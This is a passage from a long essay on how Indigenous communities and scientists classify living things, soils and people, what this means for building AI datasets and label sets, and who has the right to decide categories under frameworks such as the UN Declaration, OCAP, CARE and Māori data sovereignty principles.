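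Ludwig uses the term "hybrid kinds" for kinds that combine biological and social properties. For example, a community might distinguish two varieties of a mushroom because healers use them for different purposes. A mycologist could detect the slight differences in chemistry and appearance, but without the medical uses, and the economic and spiritual importance that comes with them, would have little reason to treat the varieties as more than minor variants of one species. A model might be able to distinguish the varieties from photographs alone, but the photographs would not show that the difference matters to the community.

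### Categories that survive a change of purpose

A developer would benefit from knowing in advance which categories different communities are likely to share. Ludwig and Weiskopf distinguish "bottleneck" categories, which people with very different aims would all pick out, from "anthropic" ones, which depend on particular human purposes. The category "jaguar" is close to a pure bottleneck. Their example of an anthropic category is the Aztec grouping of turquoises, gems that were chemically different but had religious and artistic value. Even complete knowledge of the stones' composition would give a chemist no reason to group them together.

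Categories depend on human purposes to different degrees, and widespread agreement on a category does not show how much it depends on them. Ludwig and Weiskopf note that hunters in the Amazon and the Congo may classify animals by similar criteria because they hunt. Peoples all over the world distinguish food from poison, but "edible" still depends on human purposes. To find out how much a category depends on a purpose, a researcher would have to compare people who want different things from the same organisms.

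This matters for datasets because other people reuse them. If someone labels photographs of cats by species for a conservation survey, a hunter or a geneticist can probably use the labels too. Labels that classify soils by their suitability for maize are excellent for growing maize, but engineers planning a road may have to relabel the soils.

### Hawks, sandpipers and snook

Ludwig and El-Hani have worked for years with Siribinha, the Brazilian fishing village where people disagreed on how to group ten fish, and with neighbouring Poças. Fishers and zoologists both know the animals there, so researchers can test whether the two groups' categories partly overlap.

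Nobody disputes that the fishers' gacici is the rufous crab-hawk. Ludwig and El-Hani, in *Philosophy of Ethnobiology*, report that there is almost no published research on the bird's biology. The fishers know that it calls when the tide turns and use the call to judge when to retrieve their catch. Zoologists know that some birds of prey form lasting pairs. Together, these observations suggest a hypothesis that neither group had alone, that one hawk calls to tell its mate that crabs will soon be within reach.

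For other animals, one side makes distinctions that the other does not.

| Fishers' categories | Zoologists' categories | Which labels a program could convert |
|---|---|---|
| Gacici | One hawk species | Either into the other |
| Small sandpiper | At least six species | Species into the fishers' name |
| Large sandpiper | At least five species | Species into the fishers' name |
| Three kinds of robalo | One species of snook | Fishers' names into the species |

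If the six small sandpipers were equally common, a program that had to turn "small sandpiper" into a species would be right one time in six. It would always be right when turning one of those species into "small sandpiper". The reverse is true for the robalos, so replacing either list with the other would lose information. A developer who wanted both sets of distinctions would have to store both labels.

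The robalos also show how uncertain a single entry can be. Ludwig and El-Hani count robalo espalmado as one of at least three kinds that fishers recognise within *Centropomus undecimalis*. But Renck and colleagues, working from the village's free lists, matched the same name to *Centropomus parallelus* in their species table. One of the identifications may be wrong, or villagers may use the name for both fish. Renck and colleagues headed their column "probable" species, but a program reading the crosswalk would treat the match as certain unless the crosswalk had a column for recording doubt.

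These cases fit the model of partial overlap, but so would almost any other result. In a discussion in *Navigating intercultural relations in transdisciplinary practice* with readers of Ludwig, Renck and El-Hani, Ludwig says most domains lie somewhere between complete agreement and complete incommensurability, so only those two extremes could refute the model. A stricter test would be to predict where the differences fall before collecting the names. If goals explain the three robalos, the three should differ in some way that affects fishing, cooking or selling them, and animals that nobody catches should have fewer names. The sandpipers are consistent with this, but two categories of bird are limited evidence.

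Ludwig and colleagues call a mismatch between categories "complementing" if people can work together despite it, as when conservation managers rely on an Indigenous community's care of a forest without understanding its spiritual side. They call it "conflicting" if the two sides' views lead to contradictory actions. A developer with limited time could reasonably start with the categories that would lead people to do different things.

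### One structure of nature?

Partial overlap is a compromise that people on both sides think concedes too much. Brent Berlin thought that people everywhere perceive the same biological structure. He used to empty a basket of bird skins onto a table and ask a student to classify them. The student's piles always matched those of ornithologists and of the Huambisa and Aguaruna, the peoples of the Peruvian Amazon from whom the skins came. The biologist Ernst Mayr reported a similar experience in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea, where a community had 136 names for 137 species of bird and confused only two.

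This is hard to explain by chance or by contact between the peoples involved. The view also explains why the scientific list is sometimes wrong, as with lumok and pingan, since both sides are looking at the same trees. If Berlin is right, most gaps in a crosswalk come from a mistake or from looking at the wrong level of detail, and more research should fill them.

But the student had only the skins, which show no habitat, call, season or use, so the task removes most of what the Itza' Maya notice about ch'iich'. Shared eyesight could also explain some of the agreement. Harold Conklin, whose 1954 study of the Hanunóo in the Philippines helped persuade Berlin that classifications converge, found more than 1,800 plant categories where botanists recognised fewer than 1,300 species. More botanical research would probably not close that gap, because the extra categories need not be undiscovered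 species.

### Different worlds?

The Brazilian anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro takes nearly the opposite view. He belongs to the "ontological turn", a movement in anthropology whose members hold that peoples can differ over what the world is, not only over how to describe it. In the Amazonian cosmologies he studies, as Ludwig and Weiskopf summarise them, humans and animals have the same kind of soul. Jaguars see themselves as people, humans as tapirs, and the blood they drink as manioc beer.

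A zoologist would probably classify the idea that blood is manioc beer to a jaguar as a belief about jaguars. The best argument for the ontological turn is that this classification already assumes that the liquid is blood and the beer is something people imagine. In the discussion with readers, El-Hani warns academics against taking their own ontology literally and everyone else's as metaphor. On this view, a crosswalk that paired "blood" with "manioc beer" would be misleading even if it recorded both words correctly, because the right word depends on who is drinking. Viveiros de Castro would probably not be disappointed that a crosswalk fails here. Ludwig and El-Hani quote his remark that comparing the commensurable is "a task for accountants, not anthropologists", and a crosswalk makes that kind of comparison.

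Ludwig addresses a dilemma for this position. If anthropologists only record what each people thinks exists, they are describing different views of the world, which few would object to. If they mean that all of it exists, they end up with what the anthropologist Paolo Heywood called a "bloated universe". Ludwig responds by asking what purpose a category serves for the people who use it. The Maya soil types are justified because they track real differences between fields, and a farmer who misjudged the drainage would lose a crop. Ludwig also uses this reasoning to argue for ontological self-determination, a community's freedom to express and use its knowledge in its own categories.

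This answer works less well for categories whose main purpose is not to describe. Several Indigenous peoples regard certain rivers as persons, and New Zealand has recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person. Ludwig and El-Hani concede that looking for the property of the river that "person" refers to may be fruitless. The word creates duties of care between people and the river. A crosswalk could match the river's name to the right body of water on a map and still omit those duties.

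### Translating into a language or into a list

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that the idea of a wholly untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense. Suppose a traveller reports that a people's categories are completely untranslatable. To know that these people have categories at all, and are not just making noises, the traveller must have understood some of what they say, such as which things they call by the same name and when they disagree. This requires assuming that they are mostly right about the ordinary things around them, and on that assumption much of what they say can be translated. In *Philosophy of Ethnobiology*, Ludwig and El-Hani cite Davidson when they question whether entirely incommensurable knowledge systems are coherent. Anthropologists' success in explaining the jaguar's manioc beer in English also counts against complete untranslatability.

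Davidson's argument rules out total failure of translation, but developers only need to worry about partial failure. The argument also concerns translation into a language, where speakers can always form a new phrase. English has no word for tsa' wakax, but a sentence or two gives a fair idea of it. That doesn't help an annotator who can only choose from a list of species. So people who disagree about whether a category is translatable may both be right, if some mean translation into a language and others mean translation into a fixed set of labels.

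Explaining a category in another language may take more than a sentence. Ludwig and El-Hani think that a biologist can come to understand tsa' wakax, but that this may take close familiarity with what the Tzeltal do and where they do it. When a reader raised the example of a mountain that a community regards as the mother of gods, Ludwig replied that researchers should not pretend they can fully translate such knowledge into academic language. Some entries in a crosswalk should therefore hold a description, or a note that no equivalent exists, instead of the nearest available name.

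### Would any capable learner find the same concepts?

Researchers on AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a version of Berlin's idea. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide variety of capable learners in the same environment will arrive at roughly the same concepts. If that is true, an advanced AI would already have something close to the human concept of a tree, and perhaps of harm, and people would mainly have to indicate which concept they mean.

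Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when such a match is certain. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each uses some hidden variable, or latent, to explain how the two parts are related. A latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

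Mediation means that once someone knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Anyone can measure it from either of two distant regions of the gas, and once they know it, the exact molecular motions in one region reveal almost nothing about those in the other.

By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Both regions reveal the temperature, so the temperature is part of what each region reveals about the other. Bob's latent accounts for everything that one region reveals about the other, so it must contain the temperature, perhaps along with much else. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, and then Alice could recover hers only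 if X₁ determines it. The same is true of X₂, and together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then 1,000 times more, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two batches usually agree. Knowing the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's exact bias can work out Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits, but nobody could work out the exact bias from Carol's answer. Translation works from the finer concept to the coarser one, as it does from lumok and pingan to tarap.

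The jaguar fits this scheme well. Suppose X₁ is an animal's habits and X₂ is its skeleton. Either one is nearly enough to identify a jaguar, and once a hunter and an anatomist know that the animal is a jaguar, they can learn little more about its bones from its habits. They can still learn something, since a larger jaguar may take larger prey. Anyone whose categories explain the connection between habits and bones should therefore be able to work out which animals are jaguars. A natural latent is roughly a bottleneck category that comes with a proof.

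The Maya soil types fit less well because the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same things. A soil scientist who does not record drainage makes no predictions about it, so the theorem doesn't apply. Nor does it apply to a mycologist who has never studied the grasslands of highland Chiapas. Translation may still be possible in these cases, but it isn't guaranteed.

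The theorem can cover a hybrid kind that depends on local purposes, as long as the learner observes the people who have those purposes as well as the organisms. If the learner sees only the mushrooms, the two medicinal varieties may look like trivial variants. But suppose X₁ is a mushroom's appearance and X₂ is what healers do with it. The variety might then be a natural latent, because either variable would reveal it and it would explain the connection between them.

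### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell also point to evidence that learners do converge. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be nearly impossible unless they had already narrowed down what it might mean. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations, the lists of numbers a network converts each input into. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes as the claim that increasingly capable models are approaching a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they differ in design, training data or type of input.

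Researchers have since disputed how much of the similarity is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can alone raise the usual similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, since shuffling destroys any real correspondence. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations then disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. For example, if two networks are each used to find the ten pictures most similar to a photograph of a jaguar, the two lists overlap more than chance would explain, but the distances to those pictures do not match.

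In October 2026, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reopened the question of overall convergence by showing that the correction itself can make the convergence disappear. Researchers often compare many layers of two networks and keep the highest score, and correcting that maximum can remove the trend. The agreement about neighbours remains either way, so it is the safer finding for now.

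The pattern is a bit like the one in folk biology, where peoples agree more on kinds such as the jaguar than on larger groupings such as "bird", but the comparison is limited. The Fore and European zoologists reached their bird categories independently, whereas networks often learn from overlapping collections of text and images that people have already sorted and described. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that untrained networks with random weights looked more alike than trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared data, not to a common model of reality. The largest current models may behave differently, but shared data remains a problem at any size. If most of the text about soil comes from soil scientists, a hundred models could converge on the soil scientists'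 categories, and their agreement wouldn't show whether a Maya farmer would classify soil the same way.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection. Even if models do converge, that supports only the claim that they share a statistical model of whatever produced their data. Without further argument, it doesn't show that there is a single underlying reality, let alone a single correct way of dividing it.

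The evidence is encouraging for bottleneck categories. A model trained on enough examples of animals will very likely have a concept close to balam, whoever wrote its training text. Convergence helps much less with categories that depend on local purposes. A capable model can probably learn such a category from a good description or from examples of what people do, and the hypothesis gives some reason to expect it to learn quickly. But someone has to provide that information, and the model also has to recognize when the local purpose matters. A model could identify the same fish as xaréu that a villager in Siribinha would, but it would still need to be told that the fish is carregado and that a person with a wound should eat something else.

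## Who has the right to decide the categories?

A model can only use the fact that xaréu is carregado if someone puts it in a dataset, and someone has to decide that it deserves a label. Usually a developer decides, or a government when the data are official statistics. Indigenous peoples have long argued that they should have much of this authority, and they have written rules for data that some governments and universities now recognise.

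A case from India suggests that rules about access may not be enough. In *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, cites the organisation IT for Change in reporting that a programme to digitise land records dispossessed Indigenous Adivasi communities because it made no allowance for collective ownership. Even if every Adivasi family had controlled who could read its entry, a register with room only for private owners could not have recorded that the land belonged to the community collectively.

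### What the frameworks require

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands and knowledge. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, divides it into a right over collection, "such as who is to be counted", and a right over access and use. The right over collection is closer to a right to decide the categories, but deciding whom to count is different from deciding how to classify them.

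Seven frameworks come up most often.

| Framework | Where it comes from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Article 31 | UN General Assembly, 2007 | Indigenous peoples control and develop their own knowledge and sciences |
| OCAP | First Nations in Canada | First Nations have ownership, control, access and possession of their data |
| CARE principles | Global Indigenous Data Alliance, 2019 | Collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics |
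| Māori data sovereignty principles | Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network | Māori data come under Māori governance |
| SODA (Sámi Ownership and Data Access) | Saami Council, 2024 | Sámi institutions control data they helped to produce |
| Local Contexts labels | Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation | Records display a community's terms for using them |
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster | Users need permission, and the use should benefit Māori |

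Article 31 gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their traditional knowledge and the manifestations of their sciences, including knowledge of plants and animals. A classification of trees plausibly counts, so the Iban have a right to keep and develop the distinction between lumok and pingan. But the article does not require a botanist in London to use that distinction in a database. Article 13 is closer to labelling, because it covers Indigenous peoples' "own names for communities, places and persons", but it leaves out plants, illnesses and values. The Declaration doesn't directly mention a right to control data either, though the Expert Mechanism describes that right as implied by Article 31 and twelve other articles.

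McLauchlan (2026), in *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, describes OCAP as governing how data can be used. But the First Nations Information Governance Centre, which looks after OCAP, explains the "control" in the name as extending to every stage of research, including planning. Anyone who controls the planning of a survey can choose its questions and the possible answers.

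The CARE principles complement the older FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two can conflict over categories. Databases are easier to link when they use the same categories, so interoperability favours standard ones. CARE calls for resources to create data grounded in Indigenous languages and worldviews, which would be hard to do with someone else's label set. But calling for resources is a weaker measure than giving communities the power to reject a label.

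The Māori principles probably contain the plainest claim to the right to decide categories. Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, count six principles and 16 sub-principles. Under the sub-principle on disaggregation (breaking figures down by group), collectors should code Māori data in categories that put Māori needs and aspirations first. Someone still has to judge whether a given set of categories does this. For research data, Brown and colleagues want such decisions made "in conjunction with Māori, according to Māori values", which suggests that Māori would share the decision rather than hold a veto.

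According to the Expert Mechanism, SODA is meant to let Sámi people and their representative institutions control and administer data "that they have been involved in producing". People who administer a dataset can presumably change its categories. But by this description, the principles might not cover a state register that no Sámi institution helped to produce, and such registers are the most likely to use categories chosen by outsiders.

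A community can attach a Local Contexts label to a record in a museum or database to show, for example, that it has not agreed to commercial use. The community can adapt the label's wording, so it adds its own category to the record, but the existing categories don't change. A herbarium could add a label to a specimen of pingan and still file the specimen under *A. odoratissimus*.

The Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, mainly concerns use by outsiders. Te Hiku Media, which builds its own language technology, collects and labels its own recordings, so it has already chosen the categories by the time anyone asks for a licence. It needs a clause about categories less than a community whose data is in someone else's database.

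The Expert Mechanism advises governments, companies and civil society groups to give effect to Indigenous governance in several matters, including "data classification", a term it does not define. In information security, classifying data usually means grading files as public, confidential or secret to control access. The study as a whole supports a broader reading. It criticises data systems that "impose external categories and classifications", and it defines Indigenous data governance as a right to decide "what, how and why Indigenous data are collected, accessed and used". Deciding how to collect data surely includes deciding which answers people may give. But a company could still choose the narrow reading.

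### The argument for control over categories

In 1999 the anthropologist Paul Nadasdy criticised projects that tried to integrate Indigenous knowledge into the management of wildlife and land. In a passage that Ludwig quotes, Nadasdy objects to treating such knowledge as just another kind of data for "existing management bureaucracies" to absorb. On this view, integration does not redistribute power, because scientists and managers still decide what to do.

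Integration can also serve the community well. Inuit in Hudson Bay hunt common eider ducks, so they had an obvious interest in knowing whether the ducks were declining, as reports in the 1990s suggested. The ducks spend the winter in polynyas, pockets of open water surrounded by ice. Biologists and Inuit surveyed the ducks together, using Inuit knowledge of where the important polynyas were. They found that the population had fallen by 75%, a decline the researchers thought science alone would have missed.

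But the ducks were an easy case, because both sides already had a category for them. Nadasdy's criticism applies best to knowledge that does not fit the managers' categories, such as a soil type that their survey does not list. If managers accept only what they can translate, the community's contribution will look smaller than it is, and the managers may conclude that their categories were adequate.

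Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, distinguishes two kinds of value that Indigenous knowledge can have. It has supplemental value when it adds data that scientists do not normally track, as with the polynyas. It has governance value when it helps an Indigenous people plan its own future, for instance in response to climate change. A dataset could capture all the supplemental value and none of the governance value. Suppose a developer sorted everything the Inuit know about eider ducks into the biologists' categories and trained a model on it. The model might predict duck numbers very well but be little help to a hunters' association deciding who should hunt where.

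Ludwig's case for ontological self-determination builds on Whyte's distinction and on the reasons categories differ. Communities have a right to pursue their own goals in their own surroundings. Different goals and surroundings often call for different categories, as the Maya soil types show, so that right would be worth little without the freedom to use those categories. Ludwig concludes, for example, that a conservation project should not require communities to express their knowledge in scientific terms.

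Ludwig borrows the term from Viveiros de Castro but combines it with feminist standpoint theory, whose supporters argue that people outside the centre of science can notice what insiders miss. In one example, a researcher who grew up in sub-Saharan Africa realises that a vaccine will fail in many rural areas because it needs refrigeration. The remedy there is to include such researchers in existing science. Ludwig thinks Indigenous knowledge sometimes needs a different remedy, because some of it will not fit into science however many Indigenous people participate.

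The argument is persuasive about a community's own use of its categories, but it establishes less about anyone else's use of them. It shows that a Maya farmer should not have to learn the World Reference Base to take part in a soil project, but not that the World Reference Base must include Maya soil types. Ludwig also holds that a community's categories are justified only if they serve it well where it uses them, a test Ludwig applies to scientists too. The test is sensible, but if a community's right to its categories depends on passing it, the less independent the judge is, the weaker that right becomes.

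### Categories that two peoples share in government

In *The role of political ontology for Indigenous self-determination*, Kramm (2021) considers the situation Ludwig leaves open, where an Indigenous people and a state have to make decisions together. Kramm's example is a hill in Odisha, in eastern India, where the Dongria Kondh hold that their god, Niyamraja, lives and where the mining company Vedanta Resources saw a deposit of bauxite. Kramm argues that if negotiations treat the hill as a replaceable economic resource, the Dongria Kondh have lost something important before anyone discusses terms.

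The outcome was more mixed than this argument might suggest. In 2013 India's Supreme Court ordered village meetings on whether the mine would violate religious rights. All 12 meetings opposed the mine, and the environment ministry rejected it in 2014, although Odisha's government has repeatedly tried to revive it. The Dongria Kondh therefore won on religious rights, a legal category that doesn't require a judge to decide whether a god lives in the hill. An outside category can protect people fairly well if it is broad enough and they get to say how it applies to them.

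One of the two ways Kramm proposes for a people and a state to build a shared set of categories is a "minimal" ontology, which contains only what both already accept. Kramm reads the Sámi parliaments of Finland, Norway and Sweden as an attempt at one. The older Sámi system of government, the siida, was organized around families and their land, while the Nordic states are organized around individual voters. The parliaments represent the Sámi as a people, but they follow the state's practices where the overlap left a question open. Sámi voters in Finland cast individual ballots, for example, and Norway's Sámi parliament has a party system.

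The same could easily happen to a label set. If a developer and a community keep only the categories they share, the developer's defaults will determine how the model handles everything else. A short list of agreed labels may therefore look neutral but still favour whoever writes the rest of the system.

A "comprehensive" ontology also includes categories that only one side holds, as long as the categories do not contradict each other. New Zealand's 2017 law on the Whanganui River treats it both as an ancestor, as Māori do, and as a legal person. Two guardians, one from the Whanganui iwi (tribe) and one from the government, act on the river's behalf. Neither side has to accept the other's reasons for protecting it. They still disagree about who should take part in decisions, since Māori would include ancestors, living and dead, while the government includes only living humans.

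Someone also has to set the rules for the negotiation. Kramm suggests starting with a few from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, but one of them, that anyone who can speak may take part, already excludes the river. Kramm expects the two sides to revise the rules as they go, but whoever drafts the first version has an advantage, much like whoever writes the first set of labels.

### The Maya ICBG dispute

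The argument over integration reached a crisis in Chiapas, where Brent Berlin had developed much of his theory of classification. In 1998, Berlin and the anthropologist Elois Ann Berlin started the Maya International Cooperative Biodiversity Group, or Maya ICBG, with US government funding. Their partners were El Colegio de la Frontera Sur, a Mexican research centre, and Molecular Nature, a small Welsh company. The team planned to record which plants Maya people used as medicine, look for possible drugs in them, and share any income with Maya communities through a new non-profit organisation. Searching for commercially useful organisms in this way is called bioprospecting.

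The team asked communities for consent one by one, and some agreed. A council of healers' and midwives' organisations in Chiapas objected, with support from RAFI, a Canadian campaign group. The council argued that many communities shared the knowledge, so none could sign it away alone. The Berlins replied that each community had a right to decide for itself. The Mexican partner withdrew in 2001 and the project ended.

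The dispute was mostly about consent, patents and money, but it also involved categories, because the project followed Berlin's view that traditional knowledge of living things "conforms in many respects to basic scientific principles". If that is right, a researcher can record a plant's species, the illness it treats and how to prepare it without losing much that matters. Critics thought a great deal would be lost, and in a passage Ludwig quotes, the anthropologist Ronald Nigh accused the project of "violence to Indigenous meanings of nature, medicine, and property".

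Better categories would probably not have saved the Maya ICBG. The Berlins had already published a detailed study of Maya illnesses under their Maya names, and people who opposed patents on the plants would have opposed them whatever categories the project used. The case is stronger evidence that timing matters. A community that first sees a project when its design is finished can only accept the categories or turn down the whole project. Consent gives it no way to ask for a column recording who may prepare a plant, or to object that "property" is the wrong word for what it has.

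### Refusing a category

Miole and Park (2026), researchers at the United Nations University, list questions that institutions working on AI should ask when they break data down by group. These include "who defines the categories" and who can say no. Miole and Park add that some knowledge should not be digitised at all. A person can also agree to provide information but refuse to have it recorded under a particular name.

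"Disability" is the best-documented example. In 2024 José Francisco Calí Tzay, then the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples, reported in *Indigenous persons with disabilities* that the label is "foreign to many – if not most – Indigenous societies". He wrote that many Indigenous peoples see impairments as part of natural variation and think it important that everyone has a role. Ineese-Nash (2020) notes in *Disability as Colonial Construct* that many Indigenous languages of North America have no word for the concept.

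Calling the category "foreign" does not mean that Indigenous peoples reject it, although people sometimes interpret such findings that way. A missing word is also weak evidence of a missing concept. The Tzeltal, for example, have no single word for plants, but this does not show that they lack the concept. Calí Tzay chose the subject after hearing from Indigenous persons with disabilities about the obstacles they face. The report asks researchers and officials to take account of each community's view of difference, without asking them to drop the term.

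A disability label can harm Indigenous people, but so can going without one. Calí Tzay received information from several sources that biased assessors had wrongly classified Indigenous people as having psychosocial disabilities, and reports that authorities continue to use such disabilities as grounds for taking Indigenous children from their families. In Nepal, a disability card may entitle someone to a monthly allowance, but only 64% of Indigenous persons with disabilities have one, and many do not know that the system exists. In Australia, 38% of the Indigenous population has a disability, nearly three times the rate in the general population. Without a disability category in surveys, it would be much harder to show this difference or ask for money to address it.

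An office could avoid some of this by asking on its form what help a person needs, without using the word. It could then use the answers to decide who qualifies for an allowance. The office would still be putting people in the category, perhaps without telling them, so this works better for people who dislike the word than for people who object to the classification itself.

It also matters who refuses the label, because if a council refused it for everyone, a member who wanted the card might lose it. Disabled people also claim the right to define the terms. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) read the disability movement's slogan "Nothing about us without us" as a claim to authority over definitions. An Indigenous person with an impairment may belong to two groups that each claim a say over the same word, and neither claim obviously overrides the other. A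 reasonable default would be to let individuals refuse a label for themselves and communities refuse it for data about the community as a whole. The Expert Mechanism's advice supports the first part, at least for censuses and other statistics, where the Mechanism asks collectors to respect each person's decision about whether to identify as Indigenous.

### Who speaks for a divided community?

Every framework that gives authority to "the community" needs someone to exercise it. In Chiapas, both the communities that had signed and the healers' council could claim to defend Maya rights. Brown and colleagues recommend placing authority at the appropriate level, which might be an iwi, a hapū (a smaller group within an iwi) or another Māori collective. That helps where such bodies exist and people accept them, but it does not settle which level is appropriate when two such bodies disagree.

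Defenders of Indigenous governance can fairly reply that states are divided too. Canadians disagree about census questions, but people still accept that Canada has the right to design a census. Indigenous institutions should not have to show unanimous agreement, since no other government could.

The reply works for the right to decide, but a decision doesn't show what people think. A legitimate council could choose one way of grouping fish for a project in Siribinha, and the villagers would still group them differently. The council could also leave some people out. The Expert Mechanism treats Indigenous women's governance of their own data as a separate need because they face distinct barriers. A developer should therefore record which body approved a label set, and should not claim that the labels reflect what everyone in the community believes.

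### Do the rules bind anyone who has already copied the data?

Developers get much of their training text and many of their training images by scraping, or copying web pages automatically and in bulk. A licence mainly binds people who accept it, and a label on a web page has no effect if the scraper discards it. The UN Declaration is not a treaty, and the CARE principles are voluntary unless an institution adopts them. A 2024 treaty on traditional knowledge does create a duty, but it applies only to patent applicants whose claims are based on such knowledge, who must disclose which people provided it or where it came from. The treaty does not currently provide for sharing the benefits.

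Even an institution willing to let a community govern its data may be unable to do so. Brown and colleagues report that New Zealand's universities cannot track the Māori research data they hold and do not know how much there is. They point out that people cannot govern data they cannot find. A company that has scraped much of the web is unlikely to find such data easier to track.

Some communities respond by keeping their data on local systems. At a conference in Montréal in July 2026, graduates of an Indigenous AI programme at the research institute Mila presented tools that run locally so that no data leave the community's network. One of them, a dental care app, stores health data this way. The Māori technologist Amber Craig told Te Ao Māori News that people at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are considering how to bring back data about their land and water and host them there (Hill,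 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). Local storage protects new data well, but it cannot remove copies that other people already have.

Scraping weakens a community's control over access to its data more than its control over categories. A developer who has copied a million photographs of trees still has to choose names for them, write instructions and build tests, and can consult people about those choices years later. So a community that has lost control of its data could still have a say in how developers sort it. But the community could not insist unless a law, a contract or public pressure gave the developer a reason to listen.

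### What about categories that other people need?

The word "tarap" is as useful to Malay speakers as "lumok" and "pingan" are to the Iban. If each group could veto the other's words, a shared database of Bornean trees could be left with no names. Health ministries need a common definition of disability to compare regions, and conservationists need one name for a jaguar that crosses a border.

The objection rules out a general right to control a word, but few supporters of Indigenous data governance need to claim one. Their claims mostly concern data from or about their own people, lands and knowledge. A community can refuse to have its soils recorded under the World Reference Base without stopping anyone else from using it. New Zealand's river law suggests that a record that has to serve several groups can often include a second category alongside the first.

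Some conflicts remain even when a system records both sides' categories. A land register may list both collective and individual claims to a field, but a court will eventually have to decide who can sell it. In such cases, only one side's category has practical force. Given the arguments above, I think the people who bear the consequences have the best claim to decide the categories, and a stronger one than people who merely find a standard list convenient.

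### Where the matter stands in 2026

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples issued its final study on data in August 2025. That October, a draft resolution before the UN Human Rights Council (2025) "took note" of the study, which acknowledges it without endorsing it. The UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues also called in 2025 for the meaningful inclusion of Indigenous peoples in AI development and governance, according to the United Nations. Indigenous Peoples Rights International's *Defending Territories, Protecting Defenders* (2026), a June notice for a July event in Geneva, still cited the Expert Mechanism's finding that Indigenous peoples have limited control over the collection and use of data. Miole and Park's question about who defines the categories appeared in the *UN Chronicle* in September 2026 as their opinion, not UN policy.

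National policy is uneven. Canada endorsed the UN Declaration without qualification in 2016, according to the Department of Justice Canada (2020), and its federal data strategy for 2023 to 2026 makes Indigenous data sovereignty a priority. In New Zealand, Māori experts designed a Māori Data Governance Model for the whole public service, but agencies have put little of it into practice, according to Te Kāhui Raraunga, the Māori organisation that publishes it. Norway does not break down its statistics by ethnicity, partly because such data was misused in the past. In Russia, Indigenous organisations proposed 80 indicators of their own to the federal agency for ethnic affairs, though it is unclear whether the agency adopted them. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, a guide for data journalists, notes that governments still have the power to decide whether and how to count and classify Indigenous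 peoples.

The Expert Mechanism advises companies as well as governments, but its advice is not binding. The developers of Dimensions left Indigenous research out of its classifier because, they said, there were too few training examples. Under the broad reading of "data classification", they should have involved Indigenous researchers in the decision. The developers at the Mila conference started instead with data governance, which Ali Lang described as the foundation of Portage, a tool for schoolteachers that Lang helped create. Portage serves teachers who want cultural knowledge in their lessons, so its makers can ask the people concerned what to call things. A company that trains one model for everyone would have to decide whom to ask and what to do when their answers differ.

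## What happened when knowledge holders set the categories?

Portage is new, but communities and researchers have been building tools around local categories for at least twenty years. The projects are hard to compare because people use words like "community-led" for different arrangements. In some, a community draws up the first list of categories but needs a programmer to change it, while in others researchers draw up the list and the community approves it. To tell these arrangements apart, it helps to ask who named the categories, who could change them later, who checked the results, and what the project measured.

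### A file system with no categories

The Yolngu, an Aboriginal people of north-east Arnhem Land in Australia, recorded ancestral songs on cassettes before they began keeping songs, films and family photographs on computers. A team at Charles Darwin University looked for software that would help. *Boundaries and Accountabilities in Computer-Assisted Ethnobotany* (Christie, 2006) reports that the obvious choice, a database of plant knowledge, suited the team's partners at the Darwin herbarium much better than it suited the Yolngu.

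Like Tzeltal, Australian Aboriginal languages tend to have no general word for plants. That proves little by itself, and Christie has better evidence in the connections people care about. A botanical database groups plants by evolutionary relationship. For the Yolngu, it may matter more that a plant flowers when a certain fish or wild honey is plentiful, or that it belongs to an ancestor's journey, which gives some people rights over a place. A database limited to plants would have no entries for the fish, the honey or the ancestor.

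The team found no existing program that suited this work, so it designed TAMI, which stands for Texts, Audio, Movies and Images. Those four file types are its only built-in categories. Users drag files onto the screen and can leave them without a description, or group them and add words that they can change at any time. They can also find pictures by browsing thumbnails, which helps people who don't read much.

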